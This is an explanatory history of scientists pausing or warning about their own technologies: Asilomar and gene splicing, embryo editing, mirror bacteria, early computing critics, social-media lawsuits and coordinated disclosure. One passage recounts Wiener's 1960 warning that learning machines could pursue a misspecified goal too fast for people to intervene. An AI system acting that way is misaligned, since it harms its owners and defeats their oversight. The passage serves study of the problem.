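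In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) is more worried about how the comparison affects policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons accepts that the comparison is useful in one respect, since an American president can order a nuclear attack alone and the heads of a few AI companies can decide to release models that may eventually harm millions of people. But she points out that an AI model does its harm differently, through what many users later do with it. She quotes two other critics who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general tool to the public.

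Zaidi and Dafoe, who take the comparison seriously, list further differences. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled the bomb from the start. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can survive an attack and strike back, but nobody has found a point at which more capable AI stops being useful. In 1946, people listened to the scientists' warnings largely because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, but people who warn about AI have no such event to point to.

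Hatz and Gibbons disagree less than they appear to, since one writes mostly about scholars and the other about politicians' slogans. The slogans in particular fit the history badly. The Manhattan Project was a race against a German bomb that was nowhere near ready, its secrets reached the Soviet Union while it was still running, and several of its strongest advocates spent the following years trying to undo its results.

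## Why did biologists' pause on gene splicing hold, and could it be repeated?

In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that some of the group had only just made possible. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. By contrast, Leo Szilard's attempt to keep physicists quiet about chain reactions in 1939 ended with a single refusal. The biologists' pause owed much to favorable circumstances in 1970s biology, although people usually cite it as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. Later scientists who tried something similar did not always have the same advantages.

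### The experiment Paul Berg dropped

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, a process often called gene splicing. One enzyme cuts the DNA and another joins the pieces. Scientists often insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the new gene each time it divides, so one altered cell soon becomes billions. If the bacterium can use the gene, it also makes the protein the gene encodes. Drug companies now produce insulin this way.

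In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to copy SV40 genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June she described the plan during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer gene among people. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (quoted in Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

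Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025). But he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment within months. By then his laboratory had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, but nobody there put the product into a living cell.

Pollack had no stake in the experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that he admitted he would probably have explained his worries away if they had threatened his own work. Berg and others likewise noticed that their colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky.

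Nobody could say how dangerous the experiment was. Some batches of polio vaccine in the 1950s had contained SV40 because the makers grew the vaccine in monkey kidney cells. At a meeting that Berg helped arrange in January 1973, experts reported that several million people had received contaminated vaccine with no apparent change in cancer rates. This was reassuring about the virus itself, but it didn't show what the virus's genes would do inside gut bacteria. At the same meeting, Francis Black of Yale suggested that progress against cancer might justify five or ten deaths. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead might be people who had no part in the research. Berg tested his own staff and found that they all had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had already got into them.

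### From a half-hour discussion to a moratorium

Making recombinant DNA took great skill until 1972, when Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts. Any two pieces with these ends will cling together, whatever species they came from. Berg later said this made the procedure simple enough for a high-school science class.

In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, spoke at a Gordon Conference, a private research meeting in New Hampshire. He reported that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and put the result into *E. coli*. Someone in the audience remarked that biologists could now put together any DNA they wanted.

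Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. They got half an hour on the last morning, when many participants had left. Those still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. Peterson (2010) adds in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that Singer and Söll then consulted all the participants, and that only a slim majority wanted to publish the request in *Science*. If a few people had voted the other way, the matter might have stayed private for longer.

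The academy gave the question to Berg, who gathered a small committee in April 1974. By then, other laboratories were asking for plasmids. Time's *Doomsday* reported that some wanted to do the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled being "really shocked."

That July, the committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until they understood the hazards better or could contain them. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Scientists could still join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, but the committee urged them to think carefully first. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines,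 and called for an international conference early in 1975.

In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg pointed out that people call the letter a moratorium, although the committee never thought every experiment was dangerous.

### Why everyone complied

Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed the moratorium. Much of the evidence comes from the organisers, and a discreet violation could have gone unnoticed, but Yi's history, which is fairly critical of the biologists, doesn't mention one. Some scientists also gave up work they had already begun. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to stop his own experiments of the first type.

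Scientists gave up little by joining the pause. It covered a short list of experiments, and the planned conference gave them a date to look forward to. Grace found that the committee had kept the list short partly so that others would accept it. Some of the most exciting work could continue, including experiments like the one in which Boyer, Cohen and John Morrow, a student of Berg's, had recently copied frog genes in bacteria. Rivals who wanted to do the deferred experiments all had to wait, so nobody fell behind by complying. Szilard, by contrast, had asked physicists not to publish, with no end date, just as they were competing to do so.

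The field was also small, and its leaders had signed the letter, including Boyer and Cohen, who perhaps had the most to gain from carrying on. A young biologist who ignored the letter would have offended the people who reviewed his papers and grant applications.

Institutions could have obstructed scientists who ignored the moratorium by withholding grants or enzymes, although Grace points out that nobody formally enforced it. The NIH funded most US research. In Britain, the Medical Research Council effectively banned the same experiments, and the public was already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people. Peterson also describes a company that sold the cutting enzymes and included a notice with one shipment saying they were not for the deferred experiments.

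### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited a few lawyers and 16 journalists. The journalists agreed to publish nothing until the meeting ended.

For much of the meeting, agreement looked unlikely. On the second day, a working group proposed six classes of experiment, from harmless to forbidden. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of the group's members had experience with germs that could cause epidemics. They admitted that they probably had too little. Watson, who had signed the letter seven months earlier, wanted to end the moratorium without the proposed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed.

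Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, helped the meeting make progress by promoting biological containment. He wanted scientists to develop bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would be much less serious. People who wanted to resume their research could then argue for safety at the same time.

The lawyers had an effect too. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained how a court might treat a scientist whose experiment made somebody ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the scientists' work. Alexander Capron, another lawyer who spoke that evening, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists that "there would be others who would step in" if the scientists did not take the lead. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement.

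Berg hoped to avoid formal votes the next morning, but the participants insisted on them. Only four or five opposed the statement, among them Watson and Cohen, who said he could not support wording he had not seen. Cohen later complained that people with contrary opinions had been afraid to speak, so the vote may overstate how much the participants agreed.

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended four levels of precaution, matched to the estimated risk of each experiment.

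| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that are unlikely to make an organism more dangerous | No sucking up liquids by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Could well create something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure below that outside the room, weakened bacteria |
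| High | Could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, bacteria whose growth tests have shown to be confined to the laboratory |

Berg and colleagues wanted scientists to keep deferring a few experiments they considered too dangerous even at the highest containment level. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

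Some of the precautions show how careless laboratories had become. Biologists were still sucking cultures into cotton-plugged tubes by mouth. Many had trained as chemists and knew little about handling germs.

### Guidelines with money behind them

The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH published full guidelines in mid-1976. It could withhold grants from scientists who broke them, so almost every academic biologist in the country had to comply. Companies did not have to, but David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they always complied. They had more money for safety than universities, and more to lose in a lawsuit.

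Academic laboratories followed the rules less reliably. In early 1977, a researcher at Boyer's university used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified to copy the rat insulin gene. His colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for weeks before destroying them. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory around that time thought it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

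Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded in 1976, found a legal way to avoid the strictest rules. The NIH worried about unknown fragments of animal DNA, so Genentech hired chemists to build a human insulin gene from scratch. By September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin.

The guidelines did not calm everyone. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, temporarily banned some of the research and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Members of Congress drafted bills to control the research, but none passed. Berg thought the members lost interest because the technology began to look profitable.

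The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. At a meeting the year before, experts had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. Biologists had also discovered that many animal genes contain extra stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so bacteria usually cannot make working proteins from them. The NIH later revised the guidelines nearly thirty times, and by 2015 they placed few limits on ordinary experiments. The biologists began with strict rules that were easy to change and loosened them as they learned more, which is close to what David Collingridge recommended for new technologies.

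### A success against a danger that never came

Grace studied Asilomar to see what it could teach people trying to make AI safe. She concluded that the dangers the biologists feared were almost non-existent, so their precautions are unlikely to have prevented a disaster. She therefore asked how well the precautions would have worked if the dangers had been real.

They would probably have helped somewhat, but the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers thought. The value of a partial precaution also depends on the harm. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and safety measures that halve the chance of escape. The measures would prevent half the stomach aches if that were all an escape caused, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay its destruction by only about a month.

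We also don't know whether the biologists would have stopped for good if the research had looked really dangerous. Most of them badly wanted to continue, and some believed nobody should ever restrict science. They had shown they could postpone a few experiments for seven months, which is much easier than giving up a whole field.

Grace lists the features that participants and observers thought important. Funding bodies supported the guidelines, and journalists in the room made it harder to accuse the scientists of secrecy. The scientists feared lawsuits and legislation. The field was small, with little commercial involvement at first, and the organisers kept the discussion to scientific questions. The list is plausible, but most of it comes from people's memories of one conference, and we can't test which features mattered.

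Most of the 1974 warning turned out to be a false alarm. But Berg's committee never claimed that a disaster was likely, and scientists still disagree about whether it should have known better. The mistake, if it was one, also did fairly little harm. Some experiments started seven months late, and biologists then put up with about four years of strict rules. They learned safer habits in the process, which were worth having anyway. The American swine flu campaign of 1976 was a far more harmful mistake.

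### Money, weapons and the public

Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months after both men had signed the letter calling for the pause. Berg found out a few weeks before Asilomar and was horrified, according to the historian Matthew Cobb in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). If the application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) says that one of the organisers knew and kept quiet, because the news would probably have scuttled the meeting.

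Some people at the conference did know about the patent. One of Cohen's former collaborators asked him about it there, and he refused to discuss it. Cohen maintained that Stanford had pursued the patent and that he would not profit personally. He later argued that the patent would improve safety, since Stanford could require companies to follow the NIH guidelines before letting them use the technique.

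The rules turned out stricter than the hazards required, and Cohen voted against them, so there is little sign that the patent made them too weak. But the participants had a right to know who stood to make money from their decision, and most could not take it into account. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts this as part of the meeting's "dark side".

The organisers also deliberately excluded two large subjects, military uses of gene splicing and the genetic engineering of people, as Baltimore announced at the start. Biosafety Now's *spineless again* quotes the historian Susan Wright, a member of that campaign group, who thinks these exclusions were essential to the organisers' purpose. In her view, they wanted support for a decision already made, that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. A group of politically active scientists sent the conference an open letter saying molecular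 biologists could not wisely regulate the research alone, but the participants never formally discussed it.

At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret programme to develop biological weapons.

Berg and Baltimore have defended the narrow agenda. Berg said the participants had no control over germ warfare, and that debating the ethics of future medicine would have distracted them from an urgent safety problem. Both believed the conference succeeded because it kept to questions scientists could answer. Baltimore also thought natural germs would still make better weapons than engineered ones.

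This is a reasonable defence of a four-day meeting. No safety code for laboratories would have stopped a government secretly making weapons. But the defence also limits what Asilomar can be a model for. Berg and Baltimore recognised this, and thought a similar conference would not work for stem cell research, where people disagree mainly about ethics.

In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that when scientists govern themselves, they may win public acquiescence and keep their freedom for a while, but they eventually create distrust. The quarrels in Cambridge and Congress fit his argument, since they began within two years of the conference. But a more open meeting might not have prevented them. The public might have been just as alarmed, and the scientists might have agreed on nothing.

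### Gene-edited babies

Four decades later, biologists had to consider whether to edit human embryos, a question that the Asilomar organisers had excluded. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place, which made genes much easier to alter. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change to their descendants, who cannot consent to it.

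Doudna held a small meeting in California in January 2015 and invited Berg and Baltimore. That March, the group published an article in *Science* urging scientists to strongly discourage any attempt to create gene-edited babies while society discussed the consequences. The article did not ask scientists to stop editing embryos in the laboratory. An international summit that December agreed that it would be irresponsible to create such babies until the method was safe enough and there was broad public agreement about using it.

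In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to stop the virus passing from father to child. A third child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans. Some urged him to stop, but none made the plans public. Pollack's private objection had been enough to stop Berg, who belonged to the same small community and cared about its opinion. He Jiankui apparently expected to become famous, and once he ignored his colleagues' advice, they had no agreed way to stop him.

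In 2019 Charpentier, Berg and others called for countries to ban heritable editing for a fixed period. At the latest international summit, in 2023, the organisers still considered such editing unacceptable. Cobb notes that editing embryos to have children is illegal in most countries, so the law is now the main restraint.

That restraint has gaps. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to work on embryo editing. In November 2026 Wits University reported on a national dialogue about whether South Africa should ever allow it, and for what purposes. The United States prohibits three-person IVF, a related technique in which doctors combine DNA from two women and a man in one embryo. But Emma McDonald Kennedy wrote that same month on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of such techniques, that clinics in countries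 with no rules against it now routinely offer it to foreign patients. If one country allowed embryo editing, clinics there could sell it in the same way.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life usually uses only one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down.

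A whole bacterium made of mirror-image molecules would have the same advantage. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not copy themselves inside it, and most antibiotics would probably not fit their targets. It would have trouble digesting much of the food around it, but it could live on nutrients that have no left or right form. If it spread, it might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

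In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror-image bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They recommended that nobody create them, and that funders not support work towards that goal, unless strong new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror-image cell and gave up the project. The group thought that making one would take at least ten years.

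The warning about mirror bacteria came at a much earlier stage of the technology than Berg's did. Grace found little evidence that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for risks more than fifteen years away, because experiments they could already do gave them enough to worry about. The mirror-bacteria group had more time but fewer ways to test its fears, because nobody can safely grow a mirror bacterium to see what it does.

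In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, and mirror-image life was one of their main subjects. They published 27 statements, each supported by at least a tenth of the participants, rather than trying to reach a single agreement. Cobb, who was there, describes the statement on mirror-image life as a starting point for regulation. Scientists held further meetings on the subject in Paris and Manchester that year.

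Scientists still have to agree on where to stop. A mirror-image protein doesn't pose the danger that a living mirror-image cell could, because it cannot reproduce. But researchers are also interested in making a mirror-image ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. It would make mirror-image drugs much easier to produce, and it would also be a large step towards a living mirror-image cell. Berg's committee could draw its line around experiments that looked dangerous in themselves, whereas stopping before the ribosome would mean giving up something useful because of what someone might later build with it.

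### What a pause depends on

| | Gene splicing (1974) | Heritable gene editing (2015) | Mirror-image bacteria (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the warning | As the experiments became possible | After the method was cheap and widespread | Probably a decade or more before anyone could make one |
| Who has to hold back | A small field whose leaders knew one another | Any capable laboratory working with a fertility clinic | A few specialised laboratories |
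| Funding leverage | Strong, because the NIH paid for most of the work | Weak, because patients and investors can pay | Probably strong, because the work is expensive and far from a product |
| Commercial stakes | Low, but rising quickly | High, with a fertility industry ready to sell it | Low for bacteria, higher for mirror-image drugs |
| Outcome | Everyone apparently complied | At least one scientist defied the warning | Some researchers stopped, but it is too early to judge |

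Three cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, especially since they tend to occur together. A technology that is close to market usually has more people working on it and more private money behind it. But the number of people who have to cooperate seems particularly important. Almost all scientists heeded the 2015 warning, but it still failed because one team ignored it and produced a gene-edited child.

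Timing is probably the next reason the pause held. Cobb argues that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because once large financial interests are involved, it is too late to restrict it much. The history of gene splicing partly supports him. Stanford applied for its patent during the pause, Genentech opened fourteen months after Asilomar, and within another year researchers at Boyer's university were breaking the rules in a race to copy the insulin gene. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's harder to reach today.

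A repeat therefore looks possible for mirror-image bacteria, where a few public funders could still make the work very difficult. It looks much harder for AI. In July 2026, employees of competing companies called for an international effort to pace AI development. Those companies get most of their money from investors and customers, who have no power comparable to the NIH's ability to make safety a condition of nearly every grant.

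## What happened when the makers of computers, the web and social media spoke out?

The biologists' pause on gene splicing held partly because the work needed specialists, most of whom depended on public grants. Software is harder to hold back, because anyone with a computer can copy a program, and a good programmer can often rebuild one from a description. Norbert Wiener, Joseph Weizenbaum, Tim Berners-Lee and Aza Raskin all criticised what people were doing with technologies they had helped create. They were right about a good deal, but by the time they spoke out they had little power to change it. Engineers had much more success with security flaws, and set up an emergency response team within weeks of the internet's first big accident.

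### Wiener's refusal

Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent part of the Second World War working out how to aim anti-aircraft guns at where a plane was about to be. After the war, a scientist developing guided missiles for an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. He refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that spreading information about a weapon makes its use practically certain. He did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he admitted that his refusal was only a gesture, because the company could ask the government, which owned the paper, for a copy.

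*Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), a column for an American socialist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but of limited use. That was fair, since the United States built its missiles anyway. Wiener himself soon explained why such refusals could not stop a whole field. "We do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments," he wrote in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), an extract from his book on automatic control. He thought that if responsible people gave up the subject, it would pass to the most irresponsible and venal engineers.

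So Wiener tried to warn the people automatic machines would affect. According to The New York Review of Books, he decided after the atomic bombings to work with neither government nor industry, and to spend much of his time educating the public. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, head of the American car workers' union (*Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*; Wiener, 1949). He predicted factories without workers and an unemployment crisis within ten to twenty years. Reuther was interested and arranged to meet him. But in 1969, at the end of that period, American unemployment was only 3.5%.

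### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

Wiener's most lasting warning was about machines that learn. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that played draughts and adjusted its strategy by checking which choices had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, such a program could beat its programmer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) saw two dangers in machines that learn this way.

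One was speed. People might eventually understand everything a machine did, but only long after it had finished, and an off switch is no use if they do not know when to press it. Wiener compared people in this position to patients whose muscles work but who fall over because their nerves do not report where their limbs are.

The other danger was that a machine would do exactly what its owner had asked for. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wanted. A machine trained on war games could win on points in a way that destroyed the country. People who could not interfere with a running machine should therefore make sure that they had given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

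Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and produces only what people put into it. This doesn't really answer Wiener, because the machine in his bottle factory needs no will to do harm by carrying out the owner's wrong instruction. Samuel had a better case about the computers of 1960, since a program that played draughts badly could do little harm. Wiener's article led to no rule or safety programme at the time, but it is one of the earliest clear statements of what AI researchers now call the alignment problem.

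### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of his program ELIZA in 1966. It searched for keywords in what a user typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his explanation that "I am blah" can become "How long have you been blah" whatever "blah" means. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can keep asking questions without seeming ignorant.

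Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted by Korducki in an article for History.com). The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* explains that he feared people would become harmfully attached to computers, trust them over their own judgement, and so give more power to the institutions that ran them. He wanted to keep computers away from any task that demanded wisdom.

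Weizenbaum had seen the problem earlier than the story about his secretary suggests. Shrager (2024) points out in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that in the 1966 paper presenting ELIZA's method, Weizenbaum also described how easily a program can create an illusion of understanding and warned, "A certain danger lurks there." Shrager thinks Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people misinterpret machines. The evidence, which includes an unpublished outline of experiments, is suggestive, but Weizenbaum gave a simpler account later in life.

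Readers were more interested in the method. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby consulting company, wrote his own version after reading the paper, and it spread to universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, as the first popular home computers went on sale, a magazine printed another version that was only a couple of pages long. Hobbyists typed it in and made hundreds of variants. Nobody needed Weizenbaum's own code, which disappeared from public view until 2021. He never ran the experiments he had outlined.

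He held his post at MIT until 1988 and kept speaking out until he died in 2008. Some colleagues mocked him as a "carbon-based chauvinist", and The New Republic concludes that he arguably failed to change their minds. But he was right about how people respond to chatbots. In 2023 OpenAI's head of safety wrote that a conversation with ChatGPT's new voice mode had left her feeling "heard & warm", and that it was probably like therapy, which she had never tried. His story about the secretary doesn't show whether such conversations harm people.

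### Berners-Lee's repairs

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 while working at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and released it to the public in 1991. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software, so anyone could build a browser or a website without paying or asking permission. This helped the web spread, but it also meant that Berners-Lee had no permission he could later withdraw.

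By 2010 Berners-Lee was warning in *Scientific American* that big social networks were walling off their users' information from the rest of the web. In an open letter in March 2017 he named three problems: people had lost control of their personal data, misinformation spread too easily, and online political advertising was too hard to scrutinise. Companies had already built businesses on the practices he described. A year after the letter, newspapers revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge.

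His main remedy is Solid, a system that keeps each person's data in an online store, or pod, that the person controls. An app has to ask permission to use the data, and the owner can refuse or take the same data to a rival app. The government of Flanders, in Belgium, has built services on Solid. But the largest platforms have not adopted it, and they have little reason to, because their advertising income relies on the data they hold.

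Tim Berners-Lee launched the Contract for the Web in 2019, with principles for governments, companies and citizens. Google and Facebook endorsed it, which committed them to little because nobody could enforce it. The foundation that organised it closed in 2024.

### Raskin and the endless page

Aza Raskin, an American designer, built infinite scroll in 2006 at a small software company. It loads more content as a reader nears the bottom of a page, so the reader never has to click. Raskin meant to save people effort, but reaching the bottom of a page also gives people a moment to decide whether to continue. Social media companies used his idea to build feeds that never ended.

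Aza Raskin, who designed infinite scroll, told the BBC in 2018 that it was as if companies were sprinkling "behavioural cocaine" over their products. That year he also co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against addictive design. He could not withdraw infinite scroll, because anyone can reproduce it in a few lines of code. Microsoft put a similar feature into its search engine in 2006, so feeds would probably have become endless even without him.

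Infinite scroll cannot use up 200,000 human lifetimes a day, a figure often attributed to Raskin. Eight billion people together live only about 300,000 lifetimes' worth of time each day, so they would have to scroll for an average of about 16 hours a day, leaving eight for everything else, including sleep. The figure therefore doesn't support his concern about infinite scroll, though the concern may still be sound.

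| Creator | Release | Public warning | Power the creator still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener | *Cybernetics*, 1948 | 1947–49, then 1960 | Could withhold new work, but the government owned his wartime papers |
| Weizenbaum | ELIZA, 1966 | 1966, at length in 1976 | Could teach and write, but had no control over copies |
| Berners-Lee | The web, 1991 | 2010, then 2017 | Led the body that sets web standards, which companies can ignore |
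| Raskin | Infinite scroll, 2006 | 2018 | Could only campaign |

Speaking early did not help Wiener or Weizenbaum much, so delay cannot be the whole explanation. Even Berners-Lee, who had the most formal authority, could not use it against the big companies. In 2017 he approved a web standard for copy-protected video despite protests from open-web campaigners, arguing partly that the main browsers already supported the technology.

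### The lawsuits over addictive design

Unlike Raskin, the companies that used infinite scroll can change their apps for everyone at once. Courts are now giving Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reasons to do so. Since 1996, American law has largely protected websites from liability for what their users post, but the new lawsuits target the design of the apps, including autoplay and infinite scroll.

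The first of these cases to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026 (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

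Meta then settled with 47 American states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (26 August 2026). Claims Journal puts the total at up to $18 billion. That is only about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the changes to its apps may matter more. Meta agreed to a hard cap on how long children can use them each day, no push notifications during weekday school hours, and limits on features such as "like" counts.

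A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, ended in settlements. TikTok and YouTube settled before it began, Meta settled with the second teenager on 30 October, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported the last settlement, by Snap, on 2 November. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. The companies deny designing their apps to addict young people. In October, a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned what it had told users about privacy and hate speech, and Meta plans to appeal.

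Neither a jury's finding about one person nor a settlement is a scientific result. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though some young people could still be badly affected. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, also supported the states' case, testifying that the company had consistently put profit before safety.

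New York and California passed laws in 2024 to restrict addictive feeds for children. The European Union has so far relied on its Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll and related features broke that law (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). TikTok called the finding "entirely meritless". The Commission made similar findings about Meta in July (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026). Meta's maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

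The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) says it would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling. The act and another recent proposal, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). Neither is law yet. An off switch would be weaker than the caps Meta accepted in the United States, because it depends on people noticing they have a problem.

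### The worm and the emergency centre

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers on the internet. It exploited weaknesses in common software and guessed easy passwords. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would make their machines falsely report one, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was so often that copies piled up until machines became unusable. A rough but widely repeated estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

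Within hours, Morris had a friend post an anonymous apology with instructions for stopping the worm. Hardly anyone saw it in time, because the worm had disrupted the network that carried the message.

Programmers at several universities analysed the worm and worked out fixes within days, but they had no reliable way to distribute them to everyone who needed them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded that month by funding an emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center. Anyone under attack could call it at any hour. Its staff compared each report with others, identified the weakness, pressed the software's maker for a fix, and issued an advisory explaining what to do. Other countries and companies set up similar teams, and in 1990 some of them formed an international network.

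This was quick partly because the victims included the people who ran the network and knew how to repair it. It also helped that nobody defended the worm, since no company made money from it.

### How coordinated disclosure works

An emergency centre helps after an attack has begun, but it is better to fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. In the early 1990s software makers often ignored private reports of flaws. Frustrated researchers began to publish the details, which forced the makers to act but also gave attackers flaws to exploit.

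Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the maker, or to a body such as CERT if the maker doesn't answer or many products have the flaw. The maker confirms the problem and prepares a fix. Both sides then publish on an agreed date, usually with a reference number that identifies the flaw. If the maker stalls, the researcher publishes after a deadline. CERT set its deadline at 45 days in 2000, and a Google team chose 90 days in 2014. AI developers now use much the same process for flaws their models find.

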